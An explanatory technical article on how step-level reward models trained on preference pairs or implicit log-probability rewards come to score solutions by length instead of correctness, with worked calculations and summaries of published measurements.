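# Length bias in step-level reward models trained on preference pairs, and why it reverses their rankings when the bad steps are longer

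## Step-level reward models, preference pairs and three kinds of length

A reward model is a neural network that gives text written by a language model a numerical score for quality. It has a length bias if its scores depend systematically on the length of the text, independent of its quality. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers, to guide a search through partial answers, and to train the language model further by reinforcement learning. Length bias can affect all three uses.

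A whole-response reward model gives one score to a complete answer. A step-level reward model, also called a process reward model (PRM) or a step verifier, scores each step of a solution, given the problem and the steps before it. Scoring steps is useful because a solution can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. For *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues had experts check model-written solutions in mathematics. Among solutions with the right final answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for the hardest olympiad-level set. Scoring steps also helps in choosing between solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) sampled up to 1,860 solutions per competition problem and used each kind of reward model to choose one. The step-level model chose better at every sample size.

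### What the model takes in and returns

Take a small problem. Pens cost 3 dollars and notebooks cost 5. Maya buys four pens and two notebooks and pays with a 50-dollar note. How much change does she get? A language model writes:

1. Four pens at 3 dollars cost 12 dollars.
2. Two notebooks at 5 dollars cost 10 dollars.
3. Together they cost 24 dollars.
4. The change from 50 dollars is 26 dollars.

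The third step is wrong, since 12 plus 10 is 22. A step-level reward model scores the problem with step 1, then the problem with steps 1 and 2, and so on to the end. Each of these inputs is called a prefix, so this four-step solution gets four scores. A good model might return 0.98, 0.97, 0.06 and 0.04 (the numbers are invented).

In practice, the network computes all four scores in one pass over the text, each at a marker that developers put after the step. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) explains that this works because the network reads from left to right, so the score at a marker depends only on the text before it. This suits a search, where the later steps do not exist yet.

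The fourth step is hard to label because its subtraction is correct (50 − 24 = 26) but it starts from a wrong total. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) handles this by labelling prefixes instead of isolated steps. A prefix is wrong if it contains an error, so every extension of it is wrong too. The labels for Maya's solution are then right, right, wrong, wrong, and judging the steps amounts to finding the first error.

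*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) defines the score as the probability that the step is correct, but notes that other work treats it as the probability that the partial solution will end in the right answer. These probabilities can differ. A language model that wrote "24 dollars" might correct the mistake later, so the third prefix can have a fair chance of success while containing an error. Training data built on one definition will not quite match a test built on the other.

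### Separate labels and preference pairs

The best-known training data for step-level models is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released with their paper. It holds about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. In the main phase they stopped at the first negative step, so most of the wrong solutions have no labels after their first error. Only 14.2% of the solutions end correctly, but 73.1% of the labeled steps are correct, because a long wrong solution contributes many correct steps before its first error.

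The usual way to train on such data treats every step separately. The model returns a probability r that the step is correct, and the label y is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The cross-entropy loss is

loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

The label y for Maya's third step is 0, so a score of 0.06 adds 0.06 to the loss and a score of 0.9 adds 2.3. That label's term in the sum uses only the third step's score.

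The alternative is to train on comparisons. A preference pair consists of two candidates for the same problem, one marked chosen (better) and one marked rejected (worse). The candidates may be single steps, partial solutions or whole answers. The standard statistical model for such pairs is the Bradley-Terry model. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, each item has a hidden positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers one item to another is its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r turns that share into a function of the difference between the scores:

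P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is small when the chosen candidate scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. For example, the loss is 0.20 if the chosen candidate scores 2.0 and the rejected one scores 0.5, 0.69 if they tie, and 1.70 if the two scores are swapped.

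The loss depends only on the difference between the two candidates' scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and notes that the zero level of the score is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. This leaves the model with no natural cut-off between "correct" and "incorrect", which complicates testing. The model can learn which candidate is better only from features that regularly differ between the two, which can include the number of words.

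Several groups have trained step-level reward models on preference pairs. In *Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning*, He, Shen and colleagues (2024) built a tree of possible solutions and compared steps that branch from the same point. They valued each step by the share of completions sampled from it that reached the right answer, and paired sibling steps whose values differed by at least 0.375. They then extended the better step to a right answer and the worse one to a wrong answer, and applied the loss at every step from the fork onwards, each time comparing two prefixes with the same number of steps. They got about 100,000 pairs from 6,000 grade-school problems.

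In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained on pairs of single steps that follow the same prefix, using the Bradley-Terry loss on the two steps' scores. The labels in PRM800K yielded about 26,000 such pairs. They raised the total to roughly 220,000 by using a later step from the same solution as the rejected candidate, because they considered a step that comes too early a bad next step even if it is true.

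The argument for training on pairs is that choosing among candidates means ranking them. He et al. argue that right-or-wrong labels hide differences in quality, and that label noise does less harm as long as the order within a pair stays correct. Agrawal et al. add that cross-entropy training on imbalanced data produces models that accept wrong steps. Neither argument addresses length. A pair shows which candidate is better but not why, so the model has to infer the reason.

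### Three lengths

"Longer" can mean at least three things here: more tokens (words or pieces of words) in one step, more tokens in the whole prefix, or more steps.

Suppose a training pair for Maya's problem offers two versions of the third step. The rejected one is the five-word "Together they cost 24 dollars." The chosen one reads "Adding the 12 dollars for the pens to the 10 dollars for the notebooks gives 22 dollars in all." The length gap is the length of the chosen candidate minus that of the rejected one. Counting words in place of tokens, and leaving out the problem statement, the pair looks like this:

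| Length | Chosen | Rejected | Length gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the third step | 19 | 5 | +14 |
| Words in the prefix | 35 | 21 | +14 |
| Number of steps | 3 | 3 | 0 |

When two steps share everything before them, the difference in total length equals the difference in step length, and the number of steps is the same. Such a pair can teach a model to prefer longer steps, but it doesn't compare solutions with different numbers of steps. Pairs of complete solutions can differ in all three lengths, and not always in the same direction.

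The number of steps also depends on how the solution is divided. If Maya's first two steps are joined, the solution has three steps instead of four and the first step doubles in length, but the total number of words stays the same. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues found that some language models broke their solutions into many short fragments while others wrote long paragraphs, so they had another language model redraw the boundaries before anyone labeled the steps. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists how to define a step as one of the open problems in training these reward models, and cites methods that merge neighbouring steps.

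A reward model may be biased on one kind of length and not on another. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines length bias on the tokens of a single step, where the same content gets a higher score if it is written in more words. Lightman and colleagues report a slight bias against solutions with more steps. They score a solution by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, so the score tends to fall as steps are added. If every step scores 0.95, a solution of four steps gets 0.81 and one of ten steps gets 0.60. Taking the lowest step score instead would give both solutions 0.95. The same model could therefore overrate wordy steps and, because of the multiplication, underrate solutions with many steps.

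Scores can become less reliable with length without having a length bias in the sense used here, which requires them to drift up or down. *ContextPRM* (2025) argues that as the prefix grows, a conventional step-level model becomes worse at identifying which earlier material bears on the current step. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves, under assumptions about how errors at different steps relate, that the expected squared error in the logarithm of a step-level model's score for a solution grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. Both papers describe a loss of reliability, but neither result by itself means that the scores drift in a particular direction.

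### Two ways of testing

The simplest test of a reward model is to have it score both candidates in pairs it has not seen. Its ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better candidate gets the higher score. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives this as the standard formula. Random scores would get 50%. A result below 50% is a reversal, meaning that the model scores the worse candidate higher more often than the better one. A small dip can be due to chance, but the standard error on 1,000 independent pairs is about 1.6 percentage points, so a result of 45% needs an explanation. The scores of such a model still carry information about which candidate is better, since reversing all its rankings would give 55% accuracy.

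The other kind of test gives the model one solution and has it find the first wrong step. *ProcessBench* is the usual example. It contains 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open language models, to problems from four collections that run from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. Experts located the earliest error in each, and a solution entered the set only if three of them agreed; about 30% dropped out. The right output is the position of that error, or −1 if every step is correct. (Positions start at 0, so the answer for Maya's solution is 2.)

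A step-level model gives each step a score, so testers need a threshold to locate the error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.5 and treats the first step that scores below it as the error. With the invented scores above, this rule correctly identifies the third step. For models whose scores are not simple right-or-wrong predictions, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the grade-school part of *ProcessBench* and used it throughout.

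The result is an F1 score, here the harmonic mean of two accuracies. If a is the accuracy on solutions that contain an error and b is the accuracy on entirely correct solutions, then F1 = 2ab/(a + b). A model that approves everything has a = 0 and b = 100%, so its F1 is 0. A model with accuracies of 80% and 40% gets 53%, below the ordinary average of 60%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower accuracy, which prevents a model from scoring well by always approving or always objecting.

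This test has no direct equivalent of reversal because it contains no pairs to rank. Chance accuracy is also not 50%. A solution with four steps has five possible answers, so a random guess is right one time in five. A model biased toward long steps may still pass long wrong steps and flag short correct ones, which lowers both accuracies. But a badly placed threshold also lowers F1, and models trained on pairs are especially prone to this problem because their scores have no fixed zero across problems. A low F1 is therefore weak evidence of length bias until someone checks how the mistakes relate to length.

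### How length can stand in for correctness

Suppose the rejected steps in the training pairs were usually shorter than the chosen ones, as in Maya's example. A model can then lower its loss by giving longer steps higher scores, without checking any sums. This length shortcut also predicts the labels of new pairs built in the same way. But it favors the wrong steps on a test where they are the longer ones. If the shortcut outweighs what the model has learned about correctness, ranking accuracy on that test falls below 50%.

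If the rejected steps in training were usually longer, the model may learn to prefer shorter steps. On that same test, where the incorrect steps are longer, it will then often pick the correct step because it is shorter, and its score will overstate how well it recognizes errors.

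## How preference pairs teach a model to score length

How far a model comes to favor longer or shorter steps depends on the lengths in its training pairs, and in a simple case the result is easy to calculate. Suppose that the score of a candidate is

score = q + b × length.

The term q covers everything the model has learned about whether the text is right, and b is the weight on length. If b is positive, longer text scores higher than shorter text of the same quality, and if b is negative, it scores lower. A real network can infer length from its input, and b summarizes how much its score depends on that length, although the network contains no single number b.

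### The weight on length

For one pair, let Δq be the quality term of the chosen candidate minus that of the rejected one, and let g be the length gap. The two scores differ by Δq + bg, so the Bradley-Terry loss is

loss = −log σ(Δq + bg).

Training changes b in small steps that lower the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to b is

d(loss)/db = −g × [1 − σ(Δq + bg)].

The factor in brackets is the probability that the model gives to the wrong order. It is always positive, so the direction of the update depends only on the sign of g. A pair raises b when the chosen candidate is longer and lowers it when the chosen candidate is shorter. The change grows with the size of the length gap and with the probability given to the wrong order.

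A new reward model usually starts with no idea of which candidate is better. He and colleagues, for example, built their verifier from a language model and a randomly initialized layer that outputs the score. If the two scores in each pair start out about equal, the bracket is one half for every pair, and the average slope is

−½ × (average length gap).

So b first moves in the direction of the average length gap, and it moves faster if that gap is large.

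Now take a model that can see only length, so that Δq is always 0, and pairs whose lengths always differ by exactly one unit. The chosen candidate is longer in 80% of them. The average gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, the slope at b = 0 is −0.3, and b rises. It stops rising when the upward and downward pushes are equal:

0.8 × [1 − σ(b)] = 0.2 × σ(b).

This gives σ(b) = 0.8, so b = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The model now gives the longer candidate an 80% chance of being the better one, which matches the share of pairs in which it is better. The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.50 without the model checking any of the sums.

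If the chosen candidate is shorter in 80% of the pairs, the same calculation gives b = −ln 4. The loss is again 0.50, and the model again ranks 80% of its training pairs correctly, by picking the shorter candidate. Training loss and accuracy would not distinguish the two models from each other, or from a model that recognizes 80% of the errors.

More generally, if the chosen candidate is longer in a share p of such pairs, the best weight b is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for an even split. If the chosen candidate is always longer, no finite weight is best, because the loss keeps falling as b grows. Training then keeps increasing b until it ends or a penalty on large weights stops the increase.

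The 20% of pairs that break the rule limit b but don't remove it. In 100 pairs at b = ln 4, the model gives the wrong order a probability of 0.2 in each of the 80 pairs that fit the rule and 0.8 in each of the 20 that break it. The upward push on b is 80 × 0.2 = 16 and the downward push is 20 × 0.8 = 16, so b stops changing there, even though the model still strongly favors the wrong order in the 20 pairs.

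The share of pairs with a longer chosen candidate can also mislead. Suppose the chosen candidate is one unit longer in 80% of pairs and ten units shorter in the other 20%. The average gap is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so b falls and settles at about −0.13. This length-only model ranks 80% of its training pairs wrongly, yet its loss (0.66) is lower than that of a model that scores every candidate the same (0.69). A network need not score length linearly, so it could avoid this error in such an extreme case. Still, anyone who audits a set of pairs for length needs the average gap as well as the share.

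A model that can judge quality in some pairs can still put as much weight on length as a model that can't judge quality at all. Suppose it identifies the error with near certainty in half of the pairs and can't distinguish the candidates by quality in the other half. The solved pairs hardly affect b, because their bracket is close to 0. If the chosen candidate is longer in 80% of the unsolved pairs, those pairs push b to ln 4, just as before. The best b is 0 only if length adds nothing to what the quality term already predicts.

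### What pairs with a shared prefix leave undetermined

Many step-level pairs consist of two steps that follow the same prefix. Split the score of a step into a part that depends on the prefix alone, c(prefix), and a part f that also depends on the new step. The difference in a pair is then

[c(prefix) + f(prefix, chosen)] − [c(prefix) + f(prefix, rejected)] = f(prefix, chosen) − f(prefix, rejected).

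The prefix term cancels, so the loss is the same whether that term is the number of tokens so far, the number of steps, or a judgment on whether the prefix already contains an error. The zero level of the score is therefore arbitrary for each prefix, not just for each problem.

One length-only model might add 0.1 to the score for each word in the latest step, and another might add 0.1 for each word in all the steps so far. On any pair with a shared prefix, both models return the same score difference and the same loss, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. They can still rank Maya's work differently. Her first two steps are correct and have 16 words, while her full four-step solution, which contains the wrong total, has 29. Her second and fourth steps have eight words each, so the first model gives the two-step prefix and the full solution equal scores. The second model scores the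 wrong solution 1.3 higher, which corresponds to a 79% probability that it is the better one.

A theorem in *GPO* (2025) leads to the same point for direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the pairwise loss to the language model itself and computes scores from the model's own log-probabilities. The theorem assumes that both steps in a pair continue the same prefix and that the chosen step has the higher advantage, which is how much better a step is than the average continuation from that prefix. *GPO* proves that training on such pairs has the same optimum as an objective that weights each step by its advantage. The weights don't depend on how promising the prefix is, so a step can have a high advantage even after a hopeless start.

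The loss that He and colleagues use partly fills this gap, because it also compares the two solutions after the fork, where their prefixes differ. The quality of the earlier steps after the fork therefore affects the loss, but so does their length. Suppose that every step of the better solution is five tokens longer than its counterpart. The total difference in length is 5 tokens at the fork, then 10, 15 and 20 at the next three steps. These differences add up to 50, so at the start of training the gradient on b from this pair is ten times as large as it would be from a pair of single steps.

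Even here, training doesn't determine how the number of steps affects the score, because each comparison is between prefixes with equally many steps. At test time, however, He and colleagues take the score at the end of each complete solution and keep the best of 64, and those solutions can differ in their number of steps. The method still worked well. On grade-school problems with solutions from the Mistral-7B model, it chose a right answer 82.8% of the time, against 67.6% for a majority vote. An undetermined step-count term can evidently be harmless in practice. Its value depends on the network's starting weights and on what carries over from other comparisons, and the labels don't correct it if it is bad.

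Training on separate right-or-wrong labels does not have this problem, since each prefix has its own label. But a model trained this way can still learn to give later steps lower scores, because a prefix that contains an error stays wrong as steps are added, which makes long prefixes wrong more often than short ones.

### Where the length gap in step pairs comes from

The calculation above needs only the length gaps, and those depend on how developers make the pairs.

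The most direct source is human labels on alternative steps after the same prefix, such as the 26,000 pairs that Agrawal and colleagues drew from PRM800K. Here the gap depends on how right and wrong steps differ in length, and it isn't obvious which should be longer. If each calculation has a 5% chance of a mistake, a step with one calculation is wrong 5% of the time and a step with three is wrong 14% of the time. That would make the rejected steps longer. But some wrong steps are wrong because they leave a calculation out, and those would be shorter. Only a count can settle it for a given dataset. (The pairs that Agrawal and colleagues added, with later steps as the rejected candidates, bring in any difference in length between early and late steps as well.)

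Another method builds each pair from a mistake and its correction. In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) had a language model solve problems in numbered steps and kept the solutions with wrong answers. A person or GPT-4 then found the first wrong step, which became the rejected candidate. The original model tried again from the last correct step to produce the chosen candidate. The researchers collected about 10,000 such pairs to train the language model itself.

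Lai and colleagues report that corrections by the model itself worked better than corrections by humans or GPT-4, which they attribute to the unfamiliar style of outside text. Self-correction also matters for length, because when one model writes both steps, its general wordiness affects both equally. Had GPT-4 written only the chosen steps, any habit of explaining more would have made the chosen step longer in most pairs. Self-correction can still leave a length gap, since a corrected step may need more words than the faulty one.

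Tree search produces preference pairs automatically. He and colleagues value a step by the share of completions that reach the right answer, a rule that does not use length. Preferred and rejected steps can still differ in length if the steps that lead to right answers happen to be more detailed. He and colleagues give no token lengths for the pairs in their main text, so it is unknown how large the difference is or even which steps are longer.

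In some tree searches, the rule favors short paths. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) made pairs to train a language model that answers questions using a search engine. They scored each finished answer by its word overlap with the reference answer, then multiplied the score by 0.9 for each level of depth in the tree. A perfect answer is therefore worth 0.81 at depth 2 and 0.66 at depth 4. Two sibling steps qualify as a pair if their values differ by more than 0.01, so a step could be chosen just because it reaches the same answer by a shorter route.

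Kim and colleagues limited this effect with a further filter, keeping only the pairs whose outcomes differed by at least 0.2. This cut the total from 39,578 to 15,877 and should remove most pairs that differ only in depth. Even so, the chosen step ends the path with a final answer in 37.7% of the remaining pairs, compared with 21.7% for the rejected step. They report statistics on step type, depth and value margin, but not on step length in tokens.

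*VeruSteer* (2026) describes a system that learns what to repair next in programs for Verus, a tool that proves code correct. Its preference pairs rank one attempt above a second if the first alone passes the check, if both pass but the first takes fewer rounds of repair, or if both fail but the first gets further. Preferring faster successes is not a bias if speed is part of the goal, but it becomes one when someone reads the resulting score as a measure of correctness.

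Developers can also damage good solutions. *Step-Controlled DPO* creates wrong solutions whose errors begin at a chosen step. In principle, damaging a good solution gives the most control over length. Changing "22" to "24" in the long version of Maya's third step makes it wrong but leaves it at 19 words, so the length gap is zero. If a model instead rewrites everything from that step onwards, the gap depends on how long the new ending is.

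When a reward model helps select preference pairs, its biases can carry over to the model trained on them. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 solutions per problem and scored every step with a step-level reward model. They paired each of the four correct solutions with the highest average scores with each of the four incorrect solutions with the lowest, giving 16 pairs per problem. Averaging avoids the penalty on extra steps that comes from multiplying probabilities. But if the reward model overrates wordy steps, the selected correct solutions will be wordier than correct solutions in general, and the selected incorrect ones will be terser than incorrect solutions in general. This creates a length gap that selecting by final answer alone would not have produced.

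### Confident mistakes in early reward models

The best-known evidence on how the preference for length develops during training comes from whole-response reward models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models, which are small and old by today's standards, with the Bradley-Terry loss on three sets of pairs. WebGPT has human judgments on long answers to general questions. Stack has answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. RLCD has dialogues in which a language model wrote the better and worse replies under different instructions, such as to be unhelpful.

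For each set of preference pairs, Singhal and colleagues measured how often the longer response was chosen. They also had each reward model score eight responses to the same prompt and calculated the correlation between score and length. They then repeated the training on balanced data, removing pairs until, for each size of length gap, the chosen response was longer as often as it was shorter.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
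|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen candidate is longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Ranking accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Ranking accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

In the WebGPT column, the scores correlate with length at 0.72, even though a 55.7% majority is a weak cue. In the example with gaps of one unit, that majority would give a best b of only 0.23 and lower the loss by less than 0.01. Correlation measures how much of the variation in the scores goes along with length, not how large b is, so a small b can still produce a high correlation if the model has learned little else. That is probably what happened here, since the model's accuracy was only 61.5%.

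The training records support this reading. Singhal and colleagues tracked every training pair over several passes through the data, recording the chosen candidate's score minus the rejected one's. For most pairs, the difference stayed near zero, so the models never learned to separate them. When a model did separate a pair by a wide margin, it usually gave the longer candidate the higher score, whether or not that was the chosen one.

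The confident mistakes are stronger evidence of a length term than the correct rankings are. Longer answers may well be better on average, so a model that judged only quality could also be right most often when the chosen answer is longer. But there is no clear reason why its confident mistakes would be concentrated in pairs where the rejected answer is longer. A length term would explain this pattern. If Δq is near zero for most pairs, a large difference in scores has to come from the length term bg, which has the wrong sign whenever the rejected answer is longer (g is negative).

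Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small number of easy pairs, which length alone can separate, have an outsized influence on training. To test this, they trained new models on about half of the data, keeping what they describe as low-confidence examples. The correlation with length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT, where the link between confidence and length had been strongest. The easy pairs may help models learn to score length faster, but the WebGPT models evidently could learn to do so without them.

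Balancing is a cleaner test of the calculation because it brings the average gap close to zero, which removes the initial push on b. The correlation nearly disappeared on WebGPT and Stack, as the calculation predicts. Accuracy also fell, almost to chance on WebGPT, though some of that drop may come from training on fewer pairs.

The correlation barely changed on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias is harder to remove than a count of the pairs would suggest. But part of the correlation may not be bias. A model that has learned to recognize helpful replies could score longer ones higher because they contain more help, even if its training pairs were balanced. The correlation doesn't control for quality, so telling the two explanations apart would require a test that lengthens a reply without improving it.

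### Pairs written by two different models

Much larger length gaps appear when one model writes all the chosen candidates and another writes all the rejected ones. Developers can make such pairs without a judge by taking a large and a small model from the same family and treating the large one's answer as better. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects length in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took a dataset of answers from many models, ranked by a language model judge, and generated new answers to its prompts with five pairs of models.

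| Source of chosen and rejected answers | Chosen is longer | Median gap (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | 55.3% | +64 |
| Qwen3 4B and 0.6B | 81.7% | +510 |
| Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | 81.5% | +524 |
| Gemma 2 27B and 9B | 87.0% | +723 |
| Olmo 2 7B and 1B | 47.7% | 0 |
| Olmo 2 32B and 1B | 43.8% | −8 |

A rule that always picks the longer answer would be right on more than four in five of the Qwen and Gemma pairs, but slightly worse than guessing on the Olmo 2 pairs. Bigger models don't necessarily write longer answers, so the length gap has to be measured for each pair of models. The Qwen figures are close to the 80% in the worked example. For Gemma, the same formula would give a best weight of about 1.9 if every length gap were one unit.

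Curci and colleagues also prove how much such a habit gives away. Take any yes-or-no feature of a text, such as being longer than 100 words. If the model behind the chosen answers shows the feature at a rate p₁ and the model behind the rejected answers at a rate p₂, a rule based on that feature alone has an accuracy of

½ + ½ × |p₁ − p₂|.

If the rates are 70% and 30%, for example, the rule is right 70% of the time. More data from the same two models does not help, because the difference in rates stays the same. The proof assumes that the two models write independently, given the prompt. It does not require complete answers, so the result also holds for single steps if one model always writes the chosen continuation of a prefix and another always writes the rejected one.

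Their result also shows a weakness of checking only the average gap. Suppose the large model exceeds 100 words more often than the small one on mathematics problems, by 40 percentage points, and less often on programming problems, also by 40 points. If the dataset has equal numbers of each, the feature is right only 50% of the time overall and looks useless. But it is right 70% of the time within each subject if its direction is set separately for each. A single weight b would stay at zero, but a network can tell mathematics from programming and learn a positive weight for one and a negative weight for the other. This could be another reason why balancing a whole dataset sometimes fails.

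The effect of the length gap on the trained model is less clear from this study. Curci and colleagues used the pairs for DPO, so they trained language models, not reward models. Training a small Olmo 2 model on data from many models raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 percentage points, while training it on data from a single pair of models lowered the average by 0.1 points. During training, however, the models ranked the single-pair data about 27 percentage points more accurately. High accuracy on the pairs without a gain on the benchmarks is what one would expect if the model had learned a shortcut.

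Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the Olmo 2 pairs gave poor results too. Curci and colleagues had also used a version of the loss that divides each score by the answer's length, which should weaken the effect of length. To look for other cues, they trained a simple classifier only on formatting, such as bold type and hash signs, in answers to grade-school mathematics problems. It scored a randomly picked chosen answer above a randomly picked rejected one 83% of the time for an Olmo 2 pair and 100% of the time for another pair of models. Formatting can therefore distinguish two sets of answers even when their typical lengths match.

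Curci and colleagues also drew the answers from nine models of different strength, still without a judge, which improved the average benchmark result for three of the four models they trained. A larger pool weakens a habit specific to one model, because that model no longer writes only chosen or only rejected answers. As they point out, it doesn't remove a habit that comes with ability. If stronger models generally write longer answers, the chosen answers will be longer on average however many models are in the pool.

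## How rewards made from log-probabilities grow with length

A reward model trained on pairs balanced for length is unlikely to learn to score text by its length. But length can still affect the score through its formula, whatever pairs the model was trained on. This happens with implicit rewards, which developers calculate from the probabilities that two language models assign to the same text.

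Most reward models have an extra layer that outputs the score. An implicit reward does without one. Developers start with two copies of a language model, train one and leave the other unchanged as a reference. The score of a text y is

score = β × [log π(y) − log π_ref(y)],

where π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to y after reading the problem, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, and β is a positive constant that sets the scale. Language models write one token at a time, so the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and its logarithm is a sum:

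score = β × the sum over all tokens of log(π(token) / π_ref(token)).

Each term is a token's log-ratio, so a token with a probability of 0.30 under the reference model and 0.33 under the trained model contributes log 1.1, or about 0.095. A token that training made less likely has a negative log-ratio. Before training, the two models are identical and every text scores 0. DPO compares the scores of chosen and rejected answers, so it raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

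### Step scores without step labels

Each term in the sum belongs to one token, so we can split the sum wherever a step ends. The terms up to that point add up to the prefix's score, and the terms within the latest step add up to that step's score. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, used this to build a step-level reward model, the "implicit PRM", from whole solutions alone. They sampled eight solutions to each of about 33,000 mathematics problems and checked only the final answers. They trained one version with the DPO loss on pairs of right and wrong solutions, and another with the cross-entropy loss on single solutions.

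The method worked well for choosing between solutions. Yuan and colleagues rated each solution by its lowest step score and kept the highest-rated of 4, 16 or 64. The DPO version picked a correct answer 50.4% of the time on average across three solution-writing models, and the cross-entropy version 48.4%. Their own implementation of Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by sampling many completions from it, reached 47.8% and used about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version.

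They also prove what a prefix score means. If r is the score of a complete solution, then

score of prefix = β × log(average of e^(r/β)),

where the average runs over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the solution. The prefix score is therefore a kind of average of the final scores that could still follow, with extra weight on the high ones.

This identity holds for any two language models, trained or not, because the probabilities of all possible endings add up to 1. It guarantees that prefix scores agree with the model's own final scores, but those final scores can still be wrong. Training also uses only a few endings per problem, so it leaves many prefix scores largely unchecked.

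### Why the total depends on length

If a text has n tokens with an average log-ratio of m, its score is β × n × m. Two texts with the same average but a length gap of g tokens differ in score by β × m × g. The longer text scores higher if m is positive and lower if m is negative. The product βm has the same role as the weight b in the previous section, but it can arise without unbalanced pairs.

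The sign of m depends partly on where the text came from. Suppose the reference model gives two possible next words a probability of 50% each, and the trained model gives them 80% and 20%. The log-ratios are log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. If the trained model picks the word, the average log-ratio is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19. If the reference model picks it, the average is 0.5 × 0.47 − 0.5 × 0.92 = −0.22. Over a hundred such choices, the sum rises by about 19 in the first case and falls by about 22 in the second.

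For any two models that differ, the expected log-ratio on text sampled from the trained model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is never negative. An implicit reward therefore rises with length, on average, on text the trained model generates. On text sampled from the reference, the expected log-ratio is never positive. For text from a third model, its sign depends on which of the two models predicts that text better.

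Now take a correct solution and a wrong one to the same problem, with β set to 1:

| | Tokens | Average log-ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 200 | 0.010 | 2.0 |
| Wrong solution | 400 | 0.007 | 2.8 |

The wrong solution has a higher total reward than the correct one, despite its lower average per token. Applying the Bradley-Terry model to the totals gives the correct solution only a 31% chance of being the better one. The wrong solution averages 0.007 per token, so its total passes the correct solution's total of about 2.0 at 286 tokens.

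If both averages were negative, −0.010 for the correct solution and −0.007 for the wrong one, the totals would be −2.0 and −2.8. The correct solution would then have the higher total despite its lower average, but only because it is shorter.

Balancing the pairs by length does not prevent this bias. Suppose that correct solutions always average 0.010 per token and wrong ones 0.007, and that each pair has a 400-token solution and a 200-token solution, with the correct one longer in half of the pairs. When the correct solution is longer, its total is 4.0 and the wrong solution's is 1.4, so the ranking is right. When the correct solution is shorter, its total is only 2.0, and the wrong solution ranks higher with 2.8. Ranking by total is therefore 50% accurate, although ranking by average would get every pair right. On a test where the wrong solution is always the longer one, ranking by total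 is 0% accurate.

Further training counteracts the problem. The misranked pairs have the largest loss, which training can reduce by pushing the average of wrong solutions below zero while keeping that of correct solutions above it. Extra length then makes the scores more extreme without changing their order. The cross-entropy loss directly pushes the totals of correct solutions above zero and those of wrong solutions below it. DPO compares only the two totals in a pair, so both can stay on the same side of zero.

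### Measurements

*LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect most directly. Yang and colleagues took 32 solutions to one problem from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, all written by Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a reasoning model trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Base by reinforcement learning. They plotted the running total of log-ratios for each solution, using the base model as the reference. All 32 curves trended upwards, and longer solutions tended to finish with higher scores. Wrong solutions to reasoning problems are usually longer than right ones, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the implicit reward does not reliably indicate which solution is better.

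That is a narrow basis for a general conclusion. The plot covers one problem and one pair of models, and it comes without a correlation or a ranking accuracy. The solutions also came from the trained model itself, where the total is expected to rise for any pair of models. The upward trend confirms the arithmetic, but it can't show how the same reward would treat solutions by other models. (The method that Yang and colleagues propose instead avoids the sum. It uses the log-ratio of a single fixed token placed after the solution, so there is one term however long the solution is.)

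According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Park and colleagues found the same difference in 2024. After DPO, the implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on preference data like the training set, but substantially on the trained model's own responses. A length penalty during training made the responses shorter, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in the reward on the model's own responses in 11 of 12 settings. An audit of the training pairs could therefore find little length bias even when the reward is substantially biased on the model's own responses.

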